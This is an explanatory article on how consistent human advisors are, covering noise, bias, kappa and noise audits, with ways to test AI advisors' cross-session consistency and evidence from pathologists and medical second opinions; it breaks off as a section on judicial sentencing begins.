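# How consistent human professional advisors are, and what that implies for AI advisors

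## What does it mean for an advisor to be consistent, and how is it measured?

An advisor is consistent if the same case gets the same recommendation, no matter which colleague handles it or on what day. Human professionals often fall short of this. One way to measure the inconsistency is to divide the difference between two judgments of the same case by their mean. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem With 'Noise'* gives the example of two underwriters, the insurance employees who decide what a customer pays for cover, who price the same risk at $9,500 and $16,700 a year. The quotes differ by $7,200 and average $13,100, so the relative difference is 55%, which was also the typical gap between underwriters in an audit of one insurer.

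Researchers have measured differences of this kind among doctors, judges, financial advisers and other professionals for decades. The same question now arises for AI advisors, which are AI systems that recommend a course of action to a professional or a member of the public. Most of them are large language models, programs that are trained on large amounts of text and compose an answer piece by piece. A client of an AI advisor normally sees one conversation and cannot know whether another would have produced different advice. Most of the measures researchers developed for people also work for these systems, with some adjustments.

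### Noise and bias

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) define noise in their book *Noise* as variability in judgments that should be identical. Sibony adds, in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, that the variability has to be unwanted. If two doctors give one patient different diagnoses, at least one of them must be wrong, whereas nobody minds when two film critics disagree.

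Bias, in the statistical sense, is error in one direction that remains after averaging many judgments. If all of an insurer's underwriters quote about $2,000 too little, averaging more of their quotes still gives a figure about $2,000 too low. Averaging does reduce noise, but most clients get only one judgment. Noise is also harder to notice than bias because, as Kahneman told The Conversation, a single decision can reveal a bias, but noise appears only in a set of decisions.

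The two combine in a simple equation:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here noise is the standard deviation of the errors, or their typical distance from the average error. Suppose the right premium in the opening example was $12,000. One quote is then $2,500 too low and the other $4,700 too high. The average error is +$1,100, which is the bias, and each error lies $3,600 from that average, which is the noise. The average of the two squared errors is 14.17 million. This equals the bias squared (1.21 million) plus the noise squared (12.96 million), so almost all of the error in this example is noise.

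A low quote and a high quote do not cancel out, because the insurer loses money on the underpriced policy and loses the overcharged customer to a competitor. Squaring the errors makes them all positive, so they add up instead of cancelling. The resulting equation, in which mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, is a mathematical identity. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told Nesterak that it was "completely trivial" but extremely important, and that he suspected noise was often the larger component. Whether noise or bias is larger in a given profession has to be measured. The equation also gives equal weight to errors in both directions, but a doctor would not consider a missed cancer and a needless biopsy equally bad.

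### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein further divide noise by its source. In the invented example below, three financial advisers each say what percentage of a client's savings should go into stocks. They see the same three clients on two occasions and do not remember their first answers.

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Adviser's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
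| Adviser A | 30, 38 | 42, 34 | 56, 64 | 44 |
| Adviser B | 50, 42 | 46, 54 | 58, 50 | 50 |
| Adviser C | 36, 44 | 66, 58 | 62, 70 | 56 |
| Average for the client | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 |

Level noise is the variation between the advisers' overall averages. Adviser A is cautious and Adviser C is bold, whoever the client is. The three advisers' averages are 44, 50 and 56, which have a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. In sentencing, level noise is the difference between severe and lenient judges.

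Pattern noise is an adviser's departure from this general tendency in particular cases. Adviser A recommends 6 points less than the average adviser, so we would expect 54 for Client 3, but A's two answers average 60. Adviser C is the boldest of the three but is cautious with Client 1. In a medical example from *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024), cancer specialists who outline tumors for radiation treatment may differ in how they respond to particular tumor subtypes. This is separate from one specialist's habit of always drawing larger outlines.

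Occasion noise is the difference between an adviser's own answers to the same case. In the table, the two answers are always 8 points apart, so each lies 4 points from their average. Tiredness or time pressure can cause occasion noise in people. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein report in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* that when software developers estimated the completion time of the same task on two separate days, each developer's two estimates differed by 71% on average.

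The squares add up here too. Level noise contributes 24, the stable part of pattern noise 24, and occasion noise 16. The total is 64, so the whole system's noise is 8 percentage points. The total is the same whether occasion noise is counted as part of pattern noise, as Wahid and colleagues do (24 + 40), or as a separate type, as strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021) does.

None of this counts the differences between the clients. Their averages of 40, 50 and 60 differ because the clients differ, and an advisor who ignored those differences would be consistent but useless. A formula can easily count them by mistake. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, first defined pattern noise using the spread of the case averages. They then showed that for 100 statements on which everybody agrees, 60 of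 them plausible and 40 not, this definition gives 0.49 instead of zero. They proposed a modified formula that gives zero.

When one AI model answers the same question in several sessions, any variation in its answers is occasion noise. Level noise and stable pattern noise arise when different models, or different versions of one model, answer the question.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Many recommendations are categories rather than amounts, such as whether to operate or wait, or whether to grant or refuse bail. Researchers usually report the consistency of these recommendations as agreement. Inter-rater agreement is how often different people judge the same case alike, and intra-rater agreement is how often one person judges the same case alike on two occasions.

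The obvious measure, the percentage of cases on which two raters agree, can mislead badly. Bland, in *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, imagines an observer who says yes to 20 of 100 subjects and a colleague who says no to all of them. They agree on 80 subjects, although the colleague need not have looked at a single one. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

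kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each gave their usual share of yes and no answers but assigned them at random. It equals the product of the two raters' shares of yes plus the product of their shares of no. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, as with Bland's pair.

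The same raw agreement can produce very different kappas, because chance agreement depends on how common each answer is. In both columns below, two raters judge 100 cases and agree on 90.

| | Both raters call 10% positive | Both raters call 50% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Both say positive | 5 | 45 |
| Both say negative | 85 | 45 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Chance agreement | 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 |
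| Kappa | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 |

The lower figure reflects a real difference in how often the raters confirm each other's positive findings. When positives are rare, each rater flags ten cases and the other confirms only five of them, compared with 45 out of 50 when the cases are balanced. A patient just diagnosed with a rare disease would want to know that, in this example, a second doctor would confirm only half of such diagnoses.

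A low kappa does not always mean that the raters are poor. Bland gives a formula for kappa when two raters each have a fixed probability of being right. If both are right 95% of the time, kappa is 0.81 when half the cases are truly positive, 0.61 when a tenth are, and 0.14 when one in a hundred is. Kappas from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the mix of cases was similar, and a researcher who includes extra cases of a rare condition in a sample will get a higher kappa than the clinic would. *Measuring agreement among several raters* calls this effect, in which kappa is higher when raters use all the categories about equally often, the prevalence paradox.

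Studies of AI advice have the same problem. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared how commercial recommendations from different AI providers fail, and found 95.1% agreement. But one category was so common that chance alone would have produced 93.0% agreement, and kappa was 0.29. Readers need both the raw agreement and kappa, along with how common each answer was.

Reports often translate kappa into words, calling a value between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial" agreement. The labels come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which introduced them to discuss one example, two neurologists classifying patient records for multiple sclerosis. Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary", and *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, notes that researchers do not universally accept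 the cut-offs. As Bland says, how much agreement is enough depends on what people will do with the judgment. The labels also suggest more precision than most studies have. When 94 schoolchildren said in a questionnaire and again in an interview whether they had ever smoked, kappa was 0.80, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.67 to 0.93, which includes both "substantial" and "almost perfect" agreement.

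For numerical judgments such as premiums or prison terms, researchers usually use the intraclass correlation instead of kappa. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the cases rather than from the raters or random error. In the table of financial advisers it is roughly one half, and like kappa it would rise if the clients differed more.

### How a noise audit works

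In a noise audit, several professionals independently judge the same cases so that an organization can measure how much their judgments vary. It suits groups in which any member might get the next case, such as the underwriters at one company or the doctors in one emergency room.

The organizers write realistic cases containing the information that would be in an ordinary file. Every participant gets the same material and answers a precise question, with a number if possible, because two people can both write "high risk" and mean different things. Participants must not confer before they answer. If the boss speaks first, Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly, the others move towards the boss's answer. Kahneman made a similar complaint about case conferences, where one person usually prepares the case and so gives everyone else something to agree with.

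The organizers then compare the answers. A common score is the difference between two participants' answers divided by the mean of the two, as with the premiums of $9,500 and $16,700, averaged over all pairs. For answers that cannot be negative, this score runs from 0% to 200%, and a pair scores 200% when one of the two answers is zero. *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis* reports an audit of seven experts who estimated disease risks for the sihek, a kingfisher that conservationists were preparing to release. The average difference between two experts' best guesses ranged from 94% to 151%, depending on the pathogen. The experts gave estimates in two rounds, under a protocol that includes discussion. From the first round to the second, noise rose for nine of the 20 quantities, fell for seven and stayed the same for four.

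To measure occasion noise as well, the organizers have to show people a case they have already judged but don't recognize. Studies of fingerprint examiners have done this by waiting some weeks before showing them the same prints again. Memory is the main obstacle to testing intra-rater agreement in humans, and one reason there is less evidence on it.

The organizers of an audit don't need to know the correct answer. Kahneman and colleagues compare the method to looking at a shooting target from behind, where the bull's-eye is hidden but anyone can see whether the holes are close together. Audits are therefore possible in fields where the truth emerges years later or never, but they cannot detect bias.

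### Four tests of cross-session consistency

A session is one conversation with an AI advisor, started without memory of earlier ones. Cross-session consistency is the degree to which the advisor gives the same recommendation on the same case in separate sessions. But "the same case" can mean several things, and studies of "consistency" have often tested different ones.

One way to measure an AI advisor's consistency is to send it exactly the same text in several fresh sessions. Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random from the likely continuations, so their answers can differ even when the model has not changed. Sibony said in 2021 that a machine would keep producing the same judgments as long as its algorithm did not change, which is true of a fixed scoring rule but not of a language model that chooses text this way. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) had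 a language model recommend a party to each of 6,022 survey respondents, then repeated the exercise. The model named the same party in 85% of cases. The overall distribution across parties was practically identical both times, and the paper reported no cause for concern about its findings, which were about bias towards certain parties. The advice to individual voters was less stable, since about 900 people would have been recommended a different party the second time.

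When an advisor is given the same case more than twice, a convenient measure is stability, the share of runs that return the most common answer. Stability can overstate how often two clients with the same question would get the same answer. If an advisor says "sell" in 80% of sessions and "hold" in the rest, its stability is 80%, but two clients will get the same answer only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

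One test of consistency is to present the same facts in different words. The tester changes the phrasing, the order of the facts or the spelling, but nothing that ought to affect the answer. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. They change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, in this case none, and check whether the output matches. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) treats rewording separately from exact repetition, which is useful because answers can change even when the wording doesn't. If 12% of answers change after a rewording, but 12% also change when the same wording is repeated, the rewording has had no effect. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), where "noise" means slang and other untidy text, avoided this problem in the models its researchers ran themselves by switching off the random choice of words, so that any change in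 the answer had to come from the text. Testers who cannot do that can run both wordings many times and compare the two sets of answers.

This test also requires judging which rewordings should not change the advice. "I would rather not lose money" and "I cannot afford to lose money" are worded similarly, but a good financial advisor would treat them differently.

**The same client, reassessed later.** People answer questions about themselves differently from one month to the next, even if nothing in their lives has changed. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) took real people's repeated answers to a question about their tolerance for financial risk and measured how far AI recommendations moved when the answer did. This movement is called the swing. If the first assessment leads to 40% in stocks and the second to 60%, the swing is 20 points. An advisor could pass both previous tests perfectly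 and still have a large swing, because its advice changes with every small change in the client's answers. Human advisors are difficult to test this way, since they remember the client and other things will have changed in the meantime. With an AI advisor, the tester can change the one answer and hold everything else fixed. But the tester cannot always know whether the client's situation stayed the same, and if it did not, perhaps the advice should have moved.

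**The same question after a model update.** Developers replace their models regularly, so a client who returns after some months may be talking to a different model under the same name. Repeating a question within a single day cannot detect this change. The old version might recommend selling in every session and the new version might recommend holding in every session, and both would score 100% for stability. To find the change, the tester needs a stored set of questions with the old version's answers. The new answer may well be better, but a client who acted on the old one has still received conflicting recommendations on the same facts.

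### Consistency and correctness

An advisor that gives the same wrong answer in every session is perfectly consistent. In the error equation, its noise is zero and all its error is bias. According to James, agreement among human raters likewise shows that they apply a scheme in the same way, possibly because the scheme is crude or biased.

Inconsistency limits how often an advisor can be correct. If a question has one right answer, an advisor that gives its most common answer in 80% of sessions cannot be right in more than 80% of them. Asking a model the same question many times can also help find errors, though not those it makes every time. Some methods keep the most frequent answer, and others treat disagreement among the answers as a sign that the model may be making something up.

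An advisor can give good but inconsistent advice when a question has several acceptable answers. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found that models could give high-quality advice on computer security that differed from run to run. The researchers warned that someone who hears conflicting guidance in different sessions may become confused and behave less safely, without other forum members to help sort out the contradiction. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) evaluated 15 models and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of rapid gains in capability. Much more accurate models were still inconsistent between runs and sensitive to rephrasing.

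## How often do doctors disagree with each other, with themselves and with a second opinion?

Much of the best evidence on consistency among doctors comes from pathologists, who diagnose disease by examining tissue under a microscope. A slide of tissue doesn't change between examinations, as a patient's symptoms can, so researchers can show the same slide to many pathologists, or to one pathologist twice, and attribute any difference in diagnosis to the pathologists.

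### Eight experts and 792 skin lesions

For *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues had eight pathologists diagnose 792 skin lesions. Doctors at eight German university hospitals had removed the lesions because they suspected melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The hospitals collected the lesions as patients came in, rather than picking interesting ones from an archive. The pathologists had a median of 34 years' experience. Each worked independently, using digital images of the slides and some information about the patient, and chose one of four diagnoses: invasive melanoma, which has grown into the deeper skin; non-invasive melanoma, which has not; a nevus, or ordinary mole; or anything else.

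All eight pathologists agreed on 424 lesions (53.5%), and at least five agreed on 90.9%. For the other 72 lesions, the researchers used the most experienced pathologist's diagnosis.

Unanimity among eight pathologists is a strict test, because a single dissenter breaks it. A patient is more likely to wonder whether two pathologists would agree. When seven give one diagnosis and the eighth gives another, 21 of the 28 possible pairs still agree. By this count, two of the eight picked at random agreed on between 77% and 81% of the lesions. The figure is a range because the published counts don't show how the minority votes were split. Kappa, the measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.70.

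Agreement on non-invasive melanoma was well below that average, with a kappa of only 0.43, compared with 0.74 for moles and 0.73 for invasive melanoma. All eight pathologists had chosen non-invasive melanoma for just ten of the 73 lesions that ended up with that label. Some of this disagreement was level noise, meaning that some pathologists generally chose the diagnosis more often than others. One diagnosed it in 4.7% of all the lesions and another in 18.6%, or about 37 lesions against 147. The most experienced member of the panel diagnosed non-invasive melanoma least often and invasive melanoma most often. The same person also settled the 72 undecided cases, labelling 37 as invasive melanoma and six as non-invasive, so the final labels lean that way too.

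The panel's label differed from the hospital's original diagnosis in 118 cases, or 14.9%. The eight experts all agreed on a different diagnosis in only 11 of these cases. They were divided in the other 107, so 14.9% can't be read as the hospital pathologists' error rate. The largest group of changes was 53 lesions that a hospital had diagnosed as invasive melanoma. The panel reclassified 27 of them as non-invasive melanoma and 15 as moles.

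One hospital's diagnoses differed from the panel's in only 5.7% of cases, compared with 17.5% to 19.3% at the five other hospitals that supplied enough lesions to compare. That hospital required a second pathologist to confirm every diagnosis of melanoma. It also routinely stained suspicious tissue to make certain cells visible, and often examined ambiguous lesions with a laser microscope before surgery, so the second pathologist may not be the only reason for the lower rate.

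### The same pathologist, eight months later

Joann Elmore, a professor of medicine, had a skin biopsy that pathologists interpreted in three different ways, ranging from benign to invasive melanoma. This led her to set up M-Path, a large American study of how pathologists read such biopsies. Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues reported the main results in *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (2017).

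The study recruited 187 pathologists in ten US states, and each read 48 slides from a collection of 240. At least eight months later, 118 of them read the same slides again in a different order. Nobody told them they had seen the slides before. These precautions avoid most of the risk that they would repeat their first answers from memory.

The pathologists could choose from more than 50 diagnostic terms, and together they used an average of ten different terms for each biopsy. For one slide, 36 pathologists used 18 different terms. Many of these terms lead to the same treatment, so the researchers grouped them into five classes according to what a doctor would do next. The table shows how often a second reading fell in the same class as the first.

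| Class in the first reading | Suggested treatment | Same pathologist again | A different pathologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | None | 77% | 71% |
| II: moderately abnormal mole | Cut out a margin under 5 mm | 35% | 25% |
| III: severely abnormal mole or non-invasive melanoma | Margin of 5 mm to 1 cm | 60% | 45% |
| IV: thin invasive melanoma | Margin of at least 1 cm | 63% | 46% |
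| V: thicker invasive melanoma | As for IV, perhaps with a lymph node biopsy and drugs | 83% | 77% |
| All slides | | 67% | 55% |

Overall, kappa was 0.57 for a pathologist's two readings and 0.42 for readings by two pathologists.

The last row gives a rough estimate of how much disagreement comes from occasion noise, the variation in one person's answers to the same case. Two pathologists put the same slide in different classes 45% of the time, and one pathologist reading it twice would do so 33% of the time. Occasion noise therefore accounts for roughly three quarters of the disagreement, unless many of the pathologists changed their standards between readings. Sending every slide to the same pathologist would remove only the remaining quarter.

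Most changes were to a neighboring class, but some were larger. Of 1,871 first readings of invasive melanoma (class IV or V), 87 (4.6%) changed to class I or II when the same pathologist read the case again. Of 2,150 first readings in class I or II, a similar share, 109 (5.1%), changed to invasive melanoma.

These figures come from harder conditions than everyday practice. The researchers deliberately chose many difficult slides, and only 10% of the collection belonged in class I, compared with 83% of such biopsies in practice. The pathologists also had only one slide per patient and could not order further tests or ask a colleague. To correct for the mix of cases, Elmore and colleagues estimated how often a panel of three experienced pathologists would confirm a diagnosis made in everyday practice. They estimated 82.8% overall, but only 26% for diagnoses in class II, 35% in class III and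 51% in class IV. The overall figure is high mainly because most biopsies are of ordinary moles, which are easy to recognize.

### Borderline cases, clear criteria and training

In both studies, doctors agreed well on the obvious cases but not on the borderline ones. Haggenmüller and colleagues found the same pattern when they sorted invasive melanomas by thickness. Their panel failed to reach a majority on 34 of the 103 melanomas up to 1 mm thick, but on only three of the 96 thicker ones. *Assessment of a Diagnostic Classification System for Management of Lesions* used another five-class scale for suspected melanoma. Diagnoses matched the majority's 88.6% of the time in class I and 50.8% of the time in class II. Of the class II readings that did not match, 29 were more severe than the majority's and 30 were less severe, so the errors were close to pure noise, with almost no overall direction.

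Sorting moles into classes makes this pattern likely. Abnormality is a matter of degree, so a small difference in judgment changes the class, and with it the treatment, only when a mole is near the boundary between two classes.

Doctors have some idea of which diagnoses other doctors will disagree with. In the German study, the dermatologists who first examined the lesions rated their confidence in their own diagnosis from 1 to 5. The expert panel later disagreed with 10 of the 14 diagnoses made with the lowest confidence, and with 25 of the 136 (18%) made with the highest. The dermatologists' confidence was therefore a useful but incomplete guide. Some of the disagreement arose because a microscope reveals things that nobody can see on the skin.

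Much higher agreement is possible. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues, 2026) reports on courses that taught 751 pathologists from 63 countries to measure PD-L1, a protein on the surface of some tumor cells. The pathologist estimates what percentage of the tumor cells carry the protein, and doctors use the result to decide who should receive pembrolizumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack the cancer. Two cut-offs matter for treatment, 1% and 50%.

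The trainers explained the scoring rules, went through examples and tested the participants. In the longer version of the course, which 301 pathologists attended, 15 cases from the first day's test came back on the second day under new labels. The pathologists placed a case on the same side of the 1% cut-off both times in 95.9% of readings (kappa 0.87), and on the same side of the 50% cut-off in 91.4% (kappa 0.83). Agreement with a reference score set by three experts from the test's manufacturer was 95.6% at the lower cut-off and 87.3% at the upper one.

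This is well above the 67% in M-Path, whose participants received no definitions or teaching materials, but training is only one possible reason. The lung cancer pathologists had two possible answers at each cut-off instead of five, and they saw the cases again after one night instead of eight months, so some may have remembered them. Nobody tested an untrained group on the same lung cancer slides, so the effect of the courses alone is unknown. A company that trains pathologists ran the courses, with sponsorship from Merck, which sells pembrolizumab.

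Even under these favorable conditions, about one reading in twelve crossed the 50% cut-off overnight. One tumor had a reference score of 60%, but the participants' average estimate was 44.6%, and 48% of them put it below the cut-off, so that patient's result would have depended heavily on which pathologist assessed the tumor.

Better evidence on the effect of clear criteria comes from a change in the rules for melanoma. Until 2018, American pathologists classed a melanoma as thin based partly on whether any of its cells were dividing, which is hard to judge in such small tumors. The new rules dropped this criterion and lowered the thickness limit from 1.0 mm to 0.8 mm. *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging* (Elmore, Elder and colleagues, 2018) reclassified the M-Path pathologists' existing readings under the new rules. Agreement between pathologists on thin melanomas rose from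 41% to 51%, and pathologists' agreement with themselves rose from 59% to 64%. For thicker melanomas the gains were only two or three points. Because the readings were the same, the improvement came entirely from the new rules, which relied on criteria that pathologists could apply more consistently but also changed which tumors counted as thin.

Diagnostic criteria can also drift without any formal change. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which pathologists re-read lesions diagnosed 20 years earlier, without knowing the original result. They diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the lesions that had originally been called abnormal but benign moles. If the whole profession has shifted in the same direction, two pathologists reading one of these slides today might agree with each other but contradict the original diagnosis. A study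 that compares colleagues on a single day would not detect this shift.

### How often second opinions differ

Patients can encounter disagreement between doctors when they ask for a second opinion. A difference between the first and second opinions on the same patient is called discordance, and researchers have measured it in many branches of medicine.

*Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) reviews 60 publications on cancer patients who sought a second opinion themselves. It cites an earlier literature survey in which second opinions changed the diagnosis, treatment or prognosis in 12% to 69% of cases.

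Much of this spread comes from differences in what researchers count as a change. Cancer Today reported that doctors in an online program at Stanford recommended at least a minor change to the treatment plans of more than half of 657 cancer patients. Jahanzeb's review gives a lower figure, 11.5% of 1,970 American breast cancer patients, but it covers only second readings of tissue slides and counts only discrepancies that affected care.

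Disagreement rates also depend on whether a study compares diagnoses or treatments. In a large US program that offered free second opinions through employers, specialists reviewed the records of 6,791 patients with all kinds of conditions. They changed the diagnosis in 14.8% of cases and the treatment in 37.4%. Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues (2021) report in *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* that the program confirmed 56.8% of the diagnoses and clarified another 17%.

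Heeg, Civil and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Second Opinions in Breast Cancer Diagnostics and Treatment*, studied patients who came to the Netherlands Cancer Institute for a second opinion. Of the 470 who had not yet started treatment, 137 (29.1%) had a major discrepancy between the two opinions, one likely to affect their treatment and prognosis. Another 16.2% had only a minor discrepancy. The opinions rarely differed on whether the patient had cancer, and only two diagnoses changed from malignant to benign. They usually differed on which treatment should come first. Of 334 patients whose first hospital had proposed an initial treatment, 59 received drugs before surgery instead of having surgery first, and 17 had surgery first instead of drugs.

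Treatment changed more often than diagnosis in each of the groups below. The breast cancer figures come from Heeg and colleagues, and the rest come from Jahanzeb's review.

| Patients | Diagnosis changed | Treatment changed |
|---|---|---|
| US program, all conditions (6,791) | 14.8% | 37.4% |
| US program, cancer and blood diseases (588) | 5.1% | 27.0% |
| Dutch lung cancer patients (188) | 9% | 37% |
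| Dutch breast cancer patients (470) | 0.4% (from cancer to no cancer) | 22.8% (first treatment, where known) |

Two doctors can agree on a diagnosis and still weigh the risks of an operation differently. *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology* (Lipitz‐Snyderman, Chimonas and colleagues, 2023) looked at 120 patients who came to Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer center in New York, for a second opinion. For 42 of them, the second opinion led to a new treatment plan that reviewers expected to be better. The diagnosis stayed the same in 29 of those cases. The new plan removed or reduced surgery for 21 patients and added or extended it for six.

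### Why discordance is not an error rate

The American figures do not show that 15% of diagnoses are wrong, mainly because the people in the studies are not typical patients and the second doctor does not start from the same position as the first.

Most patients never ask for a second opinion. Cancer Today put the share who do at 29% for people with cancer, and the surveys in Jahanzeb's review range from 6.5% to 42%. Those who ask often have a reason to doubt what they were told. At one neurology clinic in Greenfield and colleagues' review, 59% of the patients seeking a second opinion hoped for a different diagnosis or treatment. At an eye hospital, 41% had come because their first doctor offered no treatment or a poor prognosis. In an Israeli survey, *Seeking a second medical opinion*, patients most often wanted to check the diagnosis or had doubts about the treatment. If patients are even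 slightly good at noticing when something is wrong, the first opinions in these studies will be worse than average. The cases may also be harder than average.

Doctors also select which cases get a second opinion, and this can raise the rate of disagreement considerably. In melanoma diagnosis, the German panel disagreed with 14.9% of local diagnoses in consecutive lesions. *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists* reports on 121 skin lesions that a team at a specialist melanoma unit had picked out for further study, and the first and second diagnoses differed in 56% of them. The unit may have counted finer distinctions as discrepancies, but the diagnoses were radically different in 25% of the lesions. Similarly, Mayo Clinic confirmed the first diagnosis as complete and correct for only 12% of 286 patients referred by primary care doctors, who had presumably kept the patients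 they felt sure about.

The evidence is mixed on whether second opinions disagree with the first more often when a doctor requests them than when a patient does. In a study of 684 prostate biopsies included in Jahanzeb's review, the diagnosis changed in 41.4% of the cases that a urologist sent for review and 25.0% of those where the patient asked for one. In breast cancer, Heeg and colleagues found almost no difference, with discordance in 42.5% of second opinions requested by doctors and 45.6% of those requested by patients.

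Selection raises disagreement, but the second doctor's knowledge of the first opinion probably lowers it. Elmore and other researchers tested the effect of this knowledge in a randomized trial, *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022). They had 149 skin pathologists read a set of 18 biopsies, then read the same set again at least a year later. For a random subset of cases in the second round, the pathologists also saw a colleague's real diagnosis, which the researchers had chosen to be either more or less severe than the pathologist's own first diagnosis.

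The specialists moved towards the diagnosis they saw. When they saw a more severe diagnosis, they were 52% more likely to give a more severe one than they had before, compared with cases where they saw none. When they saw a less severe diagnosis, they were 38% more likely to give a less severe one. The influence was similar among specialists who had said that earlier diagnoses did not affect them at all, and it led some of them away from correct answers. In UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?*, Elmore advised withholding the first opinion from the second doctor if the aim is an independent view.

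A first opinion doesn't influence every doctor who reads it. In *Do First Opinions Affect Second Opinions?*, Vashitz, Pliskin and colleagues (2012) gave 332 Israeli doctors eight written cases. The odds that orthopedic surgeons would recommend a more invasive treatment were about 1.4 times as high if they read that another doctor had recommended one. Neurologists showed no significant effect. Written cases also leave out the social pressures between doctors. In a study that Jahanzeb includes, Dutch cancer specialists told interviewers that they avoided mentioning small disagreements to protect their relationship with the first doctor. Agreement between two doctors should therefore reassure a patient less if the second has read the first's letter than if they formed their opinions separately.

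New tests are another reason opinions change. More than half of the untreated Dutch breast cancer patients had an MRI scan at the second hospital, and 37% had another biopsy. Discrepancies were more common in patients who had additional imaging (51.3%) than in those who did not (37.2%). The first doctor may have given the best possible advice based on the information available. But new information cannot explain every discrepancy, since more than a third of the patients without extra scans also had one. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the scans, because doctors are more likely to order them for complicated cases.

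Finally, someone has to decide which opinion was better, and at Memorial Sloan Kettering the center's own doctors did so. They judged the likely results of each plan instead of tracking what happened to the patients. Lipitz‐Snyderman and colleagues therefore warned of institutional bias and said they did not aim to establish firm rates. The reviewing doctors did identify two patients who were worse off for having sought a second opinion. One received what they considered inferior chemotherapy, and the other had a bleeding tumor while waiting.

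### What disagreement implies about accuracy

Suppose these problems did not exist. Two doctors independently answer a yes-or-no question about an ordinary patient, such as whether a lesion is cancer, and each is right with probability p. They disagree if the first is right and the second wrong, which has probability p(1 − p), or if the first is wrong and the second right, which has the same probability. So:

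probability of disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

If the two doctors disagree 15% of the time, p(1 − p) is 0.075 and p is about 0.92, so each doctor is wrong in about 8% of cases. That is roughly half the rate of disagreement, because on a yes-or-no question exactly one of two disagreeing doctors is wrong, and here it is equally likely to be either of them. The 15% would be the first doctor's error rate only if the second doctor never made a mistake.

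| Each doctor is right | The two disagree |
|---|---|
| 99% | 2% |
| 95% | 9.5% |
| 92% | 15% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% |

The formula gives the same result if p is 0.08 instead of 0.92, because two doctors who are nearly always wrong also agree most of the time. Disagreement rates alone cannot rule out the lower value, but other evidence about doctors usually can.

A more serious problem is that doctors tend to find the same cases hard. If both doctors always get 70% of cases right and guess on the other 30%, they will disagree on half of the hard cases, which is 15% of the total, as before. But each doctor is right only 85% of the time, because they agree on the wrong answer in another 7.5% of cases. Pathologists agree much less on borderline lesions, which suggests that real cases are closer to this than to a constant p, so an estimate of 92% is optimistic. On a yes-or-no question, 15%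 disagreement means that the two doctors' average accuracy is at most 92.5%, and it can be a good deal lower.

The table also shows that two independent, equally accurate doctors cannot disagree more than half the time on a yes-or-no question, even if both guess at random. Some second-opinion programs have higher rates of disagreement. *Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany* (Weyerstraß, Prediger and colleagues, 2020) describes a service used mostly by people with orthopedic problems. Its specialists, who worked from documents and scans without meeting the patient, did not confirm 64.8% of first recommendations overall, 73.8% of those for knees and 81.5% of those for shoulders.

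There were more than two possible treatments, which raises the ceiling somewhat. But a large part of the explanation may be that people rarely seek a second opinion after hearing that they don't need an operation. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 patients need surgery and every surgeon is right 92% of the time. The first surgeon will recommend an operation to 92 of the patients who need one and to 72 who don't. If only these 164 people see a second, equally good surgeon, that surgeon will confirm about 90 of the recommendations and reject 74, or 45%. If all 1,000 patients saw both surgeons, the surgeons would disagree on only 15%. Selecting patients by the first surgeon's answer triples the apparent disagreement, and the effect is larger when fewer patients need the operation.

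Studies of back surgery show a similar spread. *Second opinions for spinal surgery* reviews research in which agreement on the need for an operation ranged from 0% to 83%, and agreement on the diagnosis from 53% to 96%. *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions*, which followed 485 patients, also reports the 53% figure. Their first diagnosis came from a surgeon, and the second from an orthopedic surgeon and a rehabilitation doctor who had to reach a consensus. For 18% of the patients, the second diagnosis was not a spinal problem. Since the two opinions came from different mixes of specialties, some of this disagreement may reflect a stable difference in outlook rather than chance variation between similar doctors.

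High rates of disagreement also don't prove that the second opinion is better. About 60% of the patients in the German program who reported their choice followed the second specialist's recommendation, and they were no more satisfied with the result than the patients who chose another treatment.

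## How much does a prison sentence depend on the judge?

Researchers study sentencing by asking how much a sentence would have changed if the case had gone to another judge. They can't count errors as they could with a pathologist's diagnoses, because no later test can show that a five-year sentence should have been four. One method is a noise audit, in which many judges sentence from the same written file. The other uses real cases from courthouses that assign each new case to a judge at random. Over many cases, random assignment gives every judge a similar mix of crimes and defendants, so a lasting difference between two judges' average sentences must come from the judges.

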